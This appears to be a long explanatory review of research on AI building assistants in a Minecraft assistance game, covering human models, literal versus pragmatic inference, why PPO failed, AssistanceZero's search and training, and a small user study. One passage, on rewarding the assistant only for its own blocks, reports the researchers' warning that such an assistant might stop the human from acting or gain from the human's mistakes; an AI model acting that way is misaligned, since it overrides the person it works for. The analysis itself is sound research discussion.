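The 64 test pairs are less varied than they appear, because six of the eight models come from the same 18 episodes and each piKL model contains one of the cloned models. If none of the five recorded players ever built the roof first, all six models are likely to assign a low probability to a player who does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) similarly found that cloned models in Overcooked did not cover the range of human play, and concluded that tests with such models cannot fully compare different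 methods.

Designers of chat assistants face the same problem when they use language models to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and the more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that most training with simulated users still relies on language models told to play a role, although several studies have found these simulators too cooperative and predictable.

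An imperfect simulation can still be useful. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), strategies that an assistant learned with simulated users carried over to people. But people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, an effect the simulation's simple rule for impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough.

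### Does the builder act as if alone?

None of the eight models chooses actions to communicate with the assistant. PPO and AlphaZero learned by building alone, and piKL's search assumes the other player does nothing. The cloned models can copy any signals people gave the helper in the nine assisted games, but their training doesn't reward them for producing new ones.

Real players may well signal their goals, since an assistant that knows more can help more, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out. For example, a player might outline the whole foundation before filling any of it in, even if this means more walking.

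Researchers call a human "literal" if they pursue the goal as if alone and "pedagogic" if they also choose actions that reveal it. A literal assistant assumes the human is literal, while a pragmatic assistant assumes the human is pedagogic and so infers more from each action. In a cooking game, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared pedagogic-pragmatic pairs with pairs in which the human acted in isolation. The pedagogic-pragmatic pairs could earn more reward because the assistant learned the recipe sooner.

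A task from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac with two target shapes shows what a literal assistant can miss. Both shapes have four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, then the assistant places the last. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1.

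A literal human always places a block at the side for A and does so half the time for B, so this block raises the literal assistant's initial belief in A, b, to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This limit is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3, so a human who wants A cannot get it in those cases. With b = 0.2, the assistant's belief in A rises only to 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. The pair's expected total reward is then 1.33 if the last block goes on top and 0.67 if it goes at the side, so the assistant completes B. Placing a block on top would not have helped the human either, because it would have made the assistant certain that the goal was B.

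### One round of best responses

To find a better pair of policies, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up four players in turn:

1. A literal human builds as if alone.
2. A literal assistant interprets actions on the assumption that this human made them. It usually chooses the reply with the highest expected reward, but sometimes chooses another.
3. A pedagogic human predicts how the literal assistant would reply to each possible action, and picks the action with the best combined result.
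4. A pragmatic assistant interprets actions as coming from the pedagogic human, and chooses the best reply.

The example depends on the literal assistant occasionally choosing a reply other than the one it rates highest. If it always chose the highest-rated reply, it would complete B whatever the human did, so the human would have no reason to prefer either action.

Suppose instead that the assistant chooses each reply with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. With b = 0.2, it answers a block at the side with another there 34 per cent of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. A human who wants A can expect a total reward of 0.68 from starting at the side and −0.24 from the top. One who wants B can expect 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top. The pedagogic human therefore places a block at the side for A and on top for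 B. A pragmatic assistant that trusts this human completely becomes certain of A after a block at the side, whatever its initial belief.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this procedure finds an optimal pair in games that meet two conditions, which they call action-separable. First, each goal must have its own signalling actions, which the pedagogic human would not choose for any other goal. Second, the pair must still be able to earn as much when the human signals as if the assistant had known the goal all along. The game with paperclips and staples fails the second condition, because the human who values staples slightly more loses 0.02 of reward by signalling.

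Their algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human and assistant actions. This is consistent with the hardness result of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which concerns assistance games in general. MBAG falls outside the special class because a player's roughly 12,000 actions are too few to give each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses a separate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work games in which one action can point to several goals.

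They tested the method without human participants, by computing the assistant's beliefs in the two-shape task for a range of initial beliefs and levels of human reliability. The literal assistant's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic assistant's approached certainty as the human became more reliable. In the example with b = 0.2, the same equations give a belief in A of 0.71 when the human's reliability parameter is 5, but only 0.31 when it is 1. In the second case, the pragmatic assistant would still build the wrong shape.

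### When people do not teach

A pragmatic assistant can go wrong if it sees signals that nobody intended. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues that a literal assistant is the safer choice when the designer does not know how people will behave.

The two-shape task illustrates the trade-off. If humans never make mistakes and want A in 20 per cent of games, the expected rewards for the last two blocks are as follows.

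| Assistant | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The literal assistant always completes B, so it earns 2 in four out of five games. The pragmatic assistant makes no mistakes with a human who signals. But a literal human who wants B starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant then wrongly completes A. On average, the pragmatic assistant does better than the literal one only if more than half of the humans signal.

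Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking, apart from ties, holds in every game with a shared reward. Their proof uses three comparisons. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic assistant does at least as well as the literal one because it is a best response to that human. With a literal assistant, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal one because the pedagogic human has adapted to that assistant. With a literal human, the literal assistant does at least as well as the pragmatic one because it is the best response to that human. Treating a literal human as pedagogic is therefore never better than treating a pedagogic human as literal.

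They also tested assistants on recordings that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost the participant two points. Some participants earned points only from their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus, so they had a reason to teach. The assistant had to infer which colours were safe, out of eight combinations.

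As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal assistant was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70 per cent of those people. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

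Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if the human model is inaccurate, a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what the person does and so gives them more control. In their example, a person who has learned the convention can get either shape, which is impossible with the literal assistant when b is below 1/3. It is not known whether people would learn the convention. The participants in the tile experiment never saw how an assistant interpreted their moves, so they could not adjust. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people playing Overcooked, who did see their partner react, learned to work around its habits. An experiment in which people play repeatedly with both kinds of assistant would be a fairer test.

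A model that predicts people's actions more accurately would not necessarily be better at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan give an example with two goals and three possible actions, which could be two houses and three places for the next block. In nine recorded games, people who want the first house choose the left place twice and the middle once, while those who want the second choose the middle twice and the right four times. Two models both assign a builder of the first house a 2/3 probability of choosing the left and 1/3 of choosing the middle. For the second house, one model assigns 1/3 to the middle and 2/3 to the right, and the other reverses these probabilities.

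The first model predicts the recorded actions better, giving them a joint probability four times as high, but the second is better at identifying the house. The first model treats a block in the middle as equally likely for both houses, so the three games where people placed one provide no evidence about which house they were building. If the houses are equally likely beforehand, the first model gives the three true goals a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125, while the second gives them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print a further factor of 2/3, but their data contain only two games with a middle block for the second house.)

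Cross entropy measures only how well a model predicts actions, so BC-combined's small advantage over piKL-combined does not show which would better teach an assistant to recognise houses. The tests that paired each assistant with every human model are more direct evidence, because an assistant has to infer something about the house before it can place the right blocks.

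## Training the assistant: why PPO fails and how AssistanceZero works

Once a designer has fixed the human model, the assistance game becomes a single-agent problem, the assistance POMDP, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle solve. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, which has worked well in other games with hidden information, such as Dota 2. In MBAG, PPO easily learned to build a house when the blueprint was part of its input, but it learned to do almost nothing without the blueprint.

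### PPO without the blueprint

In these experiments, the researchers paired the assistant with a behaviour-cloned human model; they used piKL-combined only in later experiments. In each training episode, the human model built a house drawn from the training set while PPO adjusted the assistant's network to increase the shared reward. The researchers tested each assistant with the same human model for 1,000 episodes on houses from the test set.

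| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with recurrent layers | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without recurrent layers | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with a block-placing loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
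| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO did slightly better without recurrent layers, even though they carry information from one step to the next and so should help an assistant that has to interpret a history. The two changes described below also helped a little, but even the best PPO assistant saved the human model only nine actions out of 200.

An appendix lists results for assistants trained with 21 combinations of PPO settings. Only two of these assistants built more than 1 per cent of the house. The worst contributed −14.4 per cent, and together with the human model it completed 62.4 per cent of the house, less than the human model completed alone.

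The smaller differences between PPO assistants may be due to chance. The assistant that had no recurrent layers and was rewarded only for its own actions built 3.5 per cent of the house in the main results, but the appendix lists 0.0 per cent for what appear to be the same settings. If the two figures come from separate training runs, the difference between runs is as large as the combined gain from the first two changes.

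### Why PPO learned so little

In an assistance game, much of PPO's reward comes from blocks the human places, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. A sensible guess about which house the human wants can also be wrong, so a good action is sometimes followed by a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues believe this noise is the main reason PPO failed, and that the length of the task makes it worse.

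A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the assistant's guess about a block is right 60 per cent of the time. Placing the block has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it is worth doing. But each attempt earns either 1 or −1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.98, so it takes about 96 attempts before the expected reward is two standard errors above zero. The human model also places or breaks a block about once every seven or eight steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, its rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which raises the number of attempts to about 215. PPO can reduce such noise, but it also has to learn about thousands of actions in situations that rarely repeat exactly.

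Early in training the assistant acts almost at random. Most of the blocks it places or breaks are wrong, and each mistake lowers its reward by 1, while moving around or doing nothing leaves the reward unchanged. The easiest thing for it to learn from the reward is therefore to leave the building alone. Once it stops building, it no longer gets evidence about which blocks would have been right, so it has little chance of recovering.

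PPO must also use this one signal to learn both how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to help with the first by adding a second training objective, which rewarded the network for predicting the blueprint, but the best PPO assistant's share of the house fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. The objective affected the layers that the predictor and the policy shared, but PPO did not use the predictions to calculate the best action. It still had to learn from the noisy reward how a likely wall should affect its choice of the next block.

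### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

One way to reduce the noise is to ignore the human's part of the reward. In the calculation above, this would bring the number of attempts back down to 96. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this because the PPO assistant otherwise mostly moved around, did nothing, or repeatedly placed and broke the same block.

They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant may learn to prevent the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. Over an episode, the shared reward adds up to D, the total reduction in the distance to the finished house. If the human's actions contribute H of that total, an assistant rewarded only for its own actions receives D − H. For a given amount of progress, it therefore receives more reward when the human contributes less. It can even gain from the human's mistakes, because if the human breaks a correct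 block, the assistant loses nothing and can earn 1 by putting it back.

The block-placing loss is an extra training objective that applies whenever the assistant places a block in a cell that belongs to the house. It compares the block's material with the one in the blueprint, so the assistant gets information about the right material even when it chooses a wrong one. The weight of this loss falls to zero over the first two million steps, after which PPO learns from the reward alone.

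### What AssistanceZero predicts

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It trains a network to predict the house and the human's next action directly, then uses these predictions to look ahead. The network takes in the history h and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head, π(aᴿ | h), gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head, V(h), estimates the total discounted reward still to come.
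- The goal head, p(θ | h), predicts the finished house. For each of the 1,100 cells, it gives a probability for each of the ten block types, including air.
- The human action head, p(aᴴ | h), gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

All four heads share one main network. Its input is the grid, including each cell's current block and the player who last changed it. Six convolutional blocks combine information from neighbouring cells, and two recurrent layers carry information forward in time, separately for each cell. The network can therefore relate a block the human has just broken to the rest of its wall and to what happened there earlier.

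### Choosing an action by search

To run in MBAG, AlphaZero's search needs predictions of the human's next action and the reward. AssistanceZero uses its human action head and goal head to make these predictions.

Before each action, the search builds a tree in which every node is a possible history and every branch is a pair of actions, one by each player. During training it runs 100 simulations, and each one goes through these steps:

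1. **Select an assistant action.** Starting from the current history, the search chooses the action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √(Σ N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, a)). This is the rule that piKL uses, with the policy head in place of the cloned human policy and c set to 1. Q is again an action's average return so far, and N the number of times the search has tried it.
2. **Sample a human action.** The search draws an action at random according to the probabilities from the human action head.
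3. **Compute the next state.** The simulator applies both actions to the blocks and the players' positions. This step is exact, because the rules of the world are known.
4. **Estimate the reward.** The search averages the reward over the houses that the goal head considers possible.
5. **Expand the tree.** The search repeats the first four steps until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. It adds this history and runs the network on it to obtain the four predictions.
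6. **Back up the result.** The search adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the value head's estimate of what comes afterwards, then updates the averages Q for every action on the path.

Suppose the search has tried digging 12 times, placing planks three times and waiting once. Their average returns, rescaled to between 0 and 1, are 0.5, 0.6 and 0, and the policy head gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Digging scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.68, placing planks scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.90, and waiting scores 0 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20. The next simulation therefore tries placing planks, which has the highest average return so far and fewer tries than digging.

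If that simulation has estimated rewards of 0.5 and 0.3 in its first two steps and then reaches a new history with a value of 4, the return for the first action is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.95² × 4, or about 4.4.

Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, so 100 simulations could try less than 1 per cent of them. They found it helpful to split the choice into two stages. The search first chooses a type of action, such as placing a block or moving up. For placing or breaking, it then chooses the cell and, if necessary, the material. During training, random noise added to the policy head's probabilities makes the search try some unlikely actions.

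At the end, the search assigns each action a probability proportional to N(h, a)¹·⁵. If it has tried three actions 60, 30 and 10 times, their probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The exponent gives the most-tried action a somewhat higher probability than its share of the simulations.

### Why there is no need to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Written out in full, the reward estimate in step 4 is a sum over every possible house,

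R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) p(θ | h), where the sum runs over all θ.

No computer could evaluate 10⁴⁰⁰ terms one by one, but MBAG doesn't require this because the edit distance is a sum over cells. A cell adds 0 if it matches the blueprint, 1 if it only needs a block placed or broken, and 2 if it needs a block of the wrong type replaced. Placing or breaking a block in cell x changes only that cell's part of the sum, so the reward depends only on θₓ, the blueprint's block type for that cell.

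All the houses with planks in cell x therefore give the same reward for that action, and the search can group them together. Its estimate becomes

R̂ = Σ R(s, a; θₓ = k) p(θₓ = k | h), where the sum runs over the ten block types k.

The goal head outputs these probabilities, ten for each of the grid's 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in total. The grouping works even if the contents of different cells are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

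Separate probabilities for each cell don't show how the cells depend on each other. If a roof is equally likely to be all planks or all stone, the goal head gives planks and stone a probability of 0.5 in every roof cell, just as it would if each cell had its own random material. The network can still represent this dependence during search. When the search simulates the human placing one plank, it runs the network again on the longer history, and the probability of planks can rise in all the other roof cells at once. This also lets the search account for the value of waiting for evidence, unlike the approximation by Fern and colleagues, which assumes all doubt will vanish after the next step.

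The shortcut depends on the reward being scored cell by cell. If a player earned a point only when a whole wall was correct, the expected reward would depend on the probability that all its cells were correct together, which the separate cell probabilities don't determine. A coding assistant whose goal is to pass a set of tests has the same difficulty, because whether a program passes usually depends on several lines working together. In these cases, a designer would have to predict something other than the contents of separate cells, or sample complete goals and average over them.

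### When the human's action counts as evidence

Both players' actions contribute to the reward, but only the human's action gives new information about the house. The search therefore estimates the reward for the human's action using the goal head's predictions after that action. Suppose the goal head initially gives stone a probability of 0.1 in some cell, and the simulated human then places stone there. A person who can see the blueprint would rarely do that by mistake, so the estimate should not use the earlier 0.1, which would treat the block as probably wrong.

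The assistant chooses its action without seeing the blueprint, so the choice provides no additional evidence about the house. The search can therefore estimate the action's reward from the predictions made before either player acts. The later predictions would give the same estimate on average, but each estimate would vary with the human action drawn in the simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues use the earlier predictions to avoid this extra noise.

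### An invented example

Suppose the assistant is extending the top row of a wooden wall. For the next cell, which is empty, the goal head predicts planks with probability 0.7, air with 0.2 and glass with 0.1. If a block of the wrong type earns 0, as the appendix on PPO says, placing planks has an expected reward of

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5.

If placing the wrong block type reduces the reward by 1, as the edit distance implies, the expected reward for placing planks is 0.4. Under either rule, placing planks is better than doing nothing, and placing glass has a negative expected reward.

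The human now breaks the planks the assistant just placed in the neighbouring cell. Suppose a human would do this with probability 0.01 if the empty cell should contain planks, 0.15 if it should stay empty and 0.02 if it should contain glass. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of 0.18 for planks (0.007 / 0.039), 0.77 for air and 0.05 for glass.

Under the first rule, placing planks now has an expected reward of 0.18 − 0.77 = −0.59, so the assistant should leave the cell empty. If another cell in the row has the same three probabilities and already contains planks, breaking them has an expected reward of 0.59, so one correction from the human has changed the best action from continuing the row to removing it.

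AssistanceZero's network learns from many recorded histories to make predictions that have a similar effect to this calculation, without using Bayes' rule. A video on the project page shows the result with a real player. The assistant builds the stone walls of a house one block too high. Laidlaw and colleagues report that after the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps to break the others.

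### Training the network

AssistanceZero alternates between collecting experience and updating the network. In each round, the assistant plays 64 steps with the human model in each of 256 parallel worlds, using the search to choose its actions. The program then pauses the worlds, stores the new steps in a buffer of 262,144 steps, and updates the network on 65,536 steps drawn from the buffer. The worlds then resume with the updated network. Each round draws four times as many steps as it collects, so the network trains on each step about four times on average.

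For each step t, training reduces the sum of five terms:

L = λ₁ D(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V(hₜ) − Gₜ)² − λ₃ log p(θ | hₜ) + λ₄ D(p(θ | hₜ) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(aₜᴴ | hₜ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in piKL. Gₜ is the discounted reward the pair earned from step t onwards, and p_old is the network's prediction of the house when it first processed that step.

| Term | Weight | What it trains the network to do |
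|---|---|---|
| Policy | λ₁ = 1 | Suggest the actions that the search ended up preferring |
| Value | λ₂ = 0.01 | Estimate the reward that followed |
| Goal | λ₃ = 3 | Give a high probability to the true block in each cell |
| Previous prediction | λ₄ rises from 0 to 30 | Keep its prediction of the house close to its original one |
| Human action | λ₅ = 1 | Give a high probability to what the human model did next |

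The training program has the blueprint of the true house, so it can correct the goal head at every step. This gives the goal head a much clearer signal than PPO had. If the assistant places nothing for a hundred steps, it earns no reward of its own, but each step still trains the network to predict which house the human is building. The blueprint is never part of the assistant's input, so the assistant can play without it after training.

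The fourth term exists because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The small buffer probably contributes to this. It holds 1,024 steps from each of the 256 worlds, less than one full episode of 1,500, so it can contain only a few hundred different houses at a time. A network that trains repeatedly on those houses could learn to recognise them from small details, which would not help with a new house. Keeping the network close to its original prediction helps limit this because it made that prediction before training on that step.

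As the network's predictions improve, the search makes better choices, which become better training targets for the policy head. AlphaZero learns the same way but improves by playing against itself, whereas AssistanceZero improves only the assistant and keeps the human model fixed.

*Introducing BlockAssist*, a blog post by the company Gensyn, describes a Minecraft assistant that is based on AssistanceZero but trains on recordings of its users' games. The post says that every block a user places makes the assistant smarter, but gives no measurements. An MBAG episode has at most 1,500 steps, so matching the 8.2 million steps of AssistanceZero's original training would take more than 5,000 full episodes.

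### How it differs from AlphaZero, MuZero and POMCP

AlphaZero's search models an opponent who looks for the best move, whereas AssistanceZero's search uses the human action head to predict what the human will do, including the human model's mistakes and detours. This suits finding a best response to a fixed partner, but the quality of the search then depends on those predictions, as it does for Carroll and colleagues' planning agent for Overcooked.

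MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict the consequences of its actions without being given the rules. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that MuZero assumes the player can observe everything relevant and that each action has only one possible result. Neither is true for the assistant in MBAG, where the house is hidden and the human may do any of several things next. Unlike MuZero, AssistanceZero doesn't have to learn the rules for blocks and movement, because the simulator supplies them.

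POMCP, a 2010 search method for problems with hidden information, represents a player's beliefs as a collection of possible hidden states and simulates the future from states drawn from it. AssistanceZero uses a similar search but replaces the collection with learned predictions. In MBAG, a collection drawn from the training houses would not contain the new house in a test episode, but the goal head can combine a familiar kind of roof with an unfamiliar floor plan.

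### What the search and the memory contribute

The human model and the AssistanceZero assistant together completed 79.8 per cent of the house, nine percentage points more than the human model did alone, and the human model took 42 fewer actions. The assistant built 27.0 per cent of the house, nearly four times the share built by the best PPO assistant. The assistant was tested with the same human model it trained with, so these results measure how well the algorithm learned to respond to a known partner, not how well the assistant works with people.

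The assistant did not need the search after training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off and sampled actions directly from the policy head, the assistant built 27.3 per cent of the house and the human model again took 158 actions. The policy head had already learned to choose the actions the search would select, so AssistanceZero's lead over PPO does not come from using more computation per action during the test.

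This reduces the computation needed to run the assistant. The instructions for the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, suggest a single simulation per action on a computer without a GPU, which is equivalent to sampling from the policy head. The result also means the assistant can play without the human action head, although errors in that head during training would already have influenced the policy.

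Laidlaw and colleagues also trained versions with one component missing:

| Version | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AssistanceZero | 77.5 ± 3.2% | 154 ± 9 | 25.2 ± 4.6% |
| Without recurrent layers | 69.0 ± 3.6% | 192 ± 11 | −0.6 ± 5.2% |
| Without the previous-prediction term | 76.8 ± 2.6% | 167 ± 10 | 18.1 ± 5.1% |

The margins of error are about three times as wide as in the main results, which suggests that the researchers used far fewer test episodes. Recurrent layers still clearly matter, because without them the assistant gave no measurable help with the building. The current state includes a label showing who last changed each cell, but evidently that does not replace memory. PPO, by contrast, did slightly better without recurrent layers, probably because its reward was too noisy to train the network to use memory, whereas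 AssistanceZero's goal head gets a direct correction at every step.

The evidence for the previous-prediction term is weaker. Removing it reduced the assistant's share by seven percentage points, but the margins of error for the two versions overlap.

These experiments do not show how much the assistant gained from planning ahead during training. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a simpler assistant that uses the same goal head, walks to the nearest cell where some action has a positive expected reward, and takes that action. Such an assistant would need no value head, human action head or tree search. If it did nearly as well, the main achievement would be predicting the house from the human's behaviour, and someone building a similar system could skip the part of training that takes the most compute.

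### Unequal training budgets

AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds of 16,384 steps, or about 8.2 million steps. The PPO assistants trained for 300 rounds of the same length, or about 4.9 million steps.

The difference in computation was much larger. With 100 simulations before each action, AssistanceZero ran its network roughly 820 million times to collect its experience, while PPO ran its network about once per step. AssistanceZero also reused old steps from its buffer, so its updates processed about 33 million examples. PPO went over each new batch three times, for a total of about 15 million.

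The PPO model that built houses with the blueprint trained for 32 million steps, many more than either assistant. Its success shows that PPO can learn the building itself, but the PPO assistant trained for only 15 per cent as many steps on what is surely a harder problem.

The released version of AssistanceZero may have had more training than the paper states. The example commands in the published code load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) numbered 2,000. If that number counts training rounds, this copy trained for four times the 500 rounds listed in the paper, but neither the paper nor the instructions explain what the number means.

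Laidlaw and colleagues do not report training a PPO assistant for as many steps as AssistanceZero. Another 3.3 million steps would probably not have closed a gap of 20 percentage points, since nearly all of the PPO assistants they tried built almost nothing. Training a PPO assistant for 32 million steps, the number used for the PPO builder, would better test whether PPO fails on this problem or only learns it slowly.

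## Testing whether the assistant helps

Assistants trained with PPO built almost nothing, which made them a weak comparison for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained two more assistants by imitation, using methods modelled on those behind coding tools and chatbots. They compared both with AssistanceZero using a simulated builder, then tested the better-trained one with people.

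### Two assistants trained by imitation

The "pretrained" assistant predicts what a builder would do next and does it. Its training data came from 10,000 simulated episodes in which BC-combined, a behaviour-cloned model, built houses from the training set. The researchers deleted the blueprint from the recordings and trained a recurrent network to predict the builder's actions from the rest. They compare the assistant to GitHub Copilot, which suggests how a programmer's code might continue.

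The assistant should act only when it is confident, so the researchers sample its actions at a temperature of 0.3. This means raising each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives doing nothing a probability of 0.3 and each of seven possible blocks a probability of 0.1. The adjustment cuts the chance that the assistant places a block from 70 per cent to 15 per cent, because no single block is likely. If the whole 0.7 belonged to one block, the assistant would place it 94 per cent of the time.

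An assistant can predict what a builder will do next without being helpful. If the most likely next action is to extend a wall, the person is probably about to do that anyway, so a good helper might start on the opposite wall.

The SFT assistant starts from the pretrained network and learns to imitate the expert helper from only nine episodes, the half of the 18 recorded games in which the expert helped. If the usual limit of 1,500 steps applied, these episodes contain at most 13,500 expert actions. Usually, more than half of an assistant's actions are movements.

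Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for this assistant. They varied the starting network, the length of training, the learning rate and the sampling temperature, and turned data augmentation and dropout on or off. Each version played 100 episodes with BC-combined. The best 20 then played 1,000 more, and the researchers kept the one that built the largest share of the house. It had trained for 100 passes through the recordings, the longest option in the search, so longer training might have improved it.

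The human data for both SFT and AssistanceZero came from the same 18 games. But AssistanceZero also practised for 8.2 million steps, with the reward and the true blueprint available to its training program. The SFT assistant had no such practice, so its results do not show how well SFT would work with thousands of recorded games. The researchers did not train an RLHF assistant because they considered the method hard to apply to MBAG.

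### Results with a simulated builder

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the three assistants with piKL-combined, the human model that AssistanceZero had trained with, on houses from the test set.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 90.0 ± 0.8% | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 ± 0.7% | 240 ± 4 | 2.3 ± 0.5% |
| SFT | 90.4 ± 0.7% | 241 ± 4 | 2.9 ± 0.3% |
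| AssistanceZero | 92.6 ± 2.4% | 179 ± 11 | 26.0 ± 3.3% |

AssistanceZero saved the human model 66 actions, or 27 per cent. The pretrained assistant saved five and the SFT assistant saved four, a difference within the margins of error, so fine-tuning on expert data added almost nothing to pretraining here.

The human model and AssistanceZero together also completed slightly more of the house than the human model alone, but the margins of error overlap. AssistanceZero's margins are about three times as wide as the others, which would fit roughly 100 test episodes rather than the 1,000 the researchers describe. Even so, the reduction in human actions is far too large to be due to chance.

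AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same partner, whereas the researchers had chosen the SFT settings with BC-combined. The choice of partner can matter a lot. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired every assistant with every human model, one of the two builders trained purely for reward needed more actions with this assistant than alone (450 versus 389). That builder works much faster than people do, so the assistant may have misinterpreted its actions. A test with real people was needed to find out whether the assistant would have similar trouble with them.

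### The study with sixteen people

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 participants and paid them $20 each. Each participant received a different house from the test set. According to the project page, none of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses before.

After reading a guide to the controls, each participant built the house alone for practice. They then built the same house four more times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The expert was Micah Carroll, an experienced Minecraft player and the lead author of the Overcooked study. He was not an author of the AssistanceZero paper.

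The order of the four conditions followed a Latin square design, in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. The study was single-blind, so participants did not know which assistant they were playing with or whether the three assistants differed. They could still have guessed from the way one assistant moved that it was human.

After each build, participants rated the assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5.

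| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

The participants clearly preferred AssistanceZero to the SFT assistant, which they described as not helpful at all. A caption in the paper calls AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert, but the main text more accurately reports a sizeable gap. AssistanceZero's average score is close to the middle of the scale, about 60 per cent of the way from the SFT assistant's score to the expert's.

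The researchers also counted the blocks each participant placed or broke, and divided the count by the number the same person needed alone. A person who used 240 actions alone and 192 with an assistant would have a ratio of 0.8. The ratio helps account for differences in house size and in how careful participants were. With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided t-test). The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a chart.

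In written comments, participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke several others that were wrong for the same reason. Participants also answered survey questions about whether the assistant had understood their intentions, whether its behaviour was predictable and whether they would rather have built alone.

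### What sixteen people can show

A t-test compares the average reduction with its standard error, which measures how much that average would vary from one group of participants to another. If Laidlaw and colleagues tested the 16 ratios against 1, the average reduction had to be at least 1.75 standard errors to pass their one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the assistant creates work, would have required 2.13, and the published p-value is not enough to tell whether the result would pass. Some of the PPO assistants did create work, so a two-sided test would have been the safer choice.

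Small studies can also miss real benefits. If the average reduction is half as large as its standard deviation across people, conventionally called a medium effect, a one-sided test with 16 people would detect it only about 60 per cent of the time. *Talking-to-Build* reports a calculation for a somewhat different analysis, which required at least 24 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect. The study recruited 30.

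The study is therefore good evidence that AssistanceZero helps people more than the SFT assistant does, and reasonable evidence that it saves them some actions. It is too small to estimate that saving precisely or to show whether beginners benefit more than experienced players. It could also have missed uncommon problems. If the assistant badly misreads one person in 20, there is a 44 per cent chance that a group of 16 includes no such person.

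The comparison with human help is also limited because it depends on one expert. A different expert might have scored higher or lower, and adding participants would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Building the same house five times

People get better at building a house each time they build it. The practice round reduces this effect, because much of the improvement probably comes from learning the controls and seeing the blueprint for the first time, but people are likely to keep improving somewhat after it.

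Suppose a participant needs 230 actions for the first build after practice, and then 220, 210 and 200, whatever the assistant does. If this person builds alone first and with a useless assistant last, the ratio of assisted to unassisted actions is 200/230, or 0.87, and the assistant appears to save 13 per cent of the work. If someone else does these two builds in the opposite order, the ratio is 1.15. The two ratios average 1.01, so balancing the order almost removes the error, but the order still adds variation between people, which makes a real saving harder to detect.

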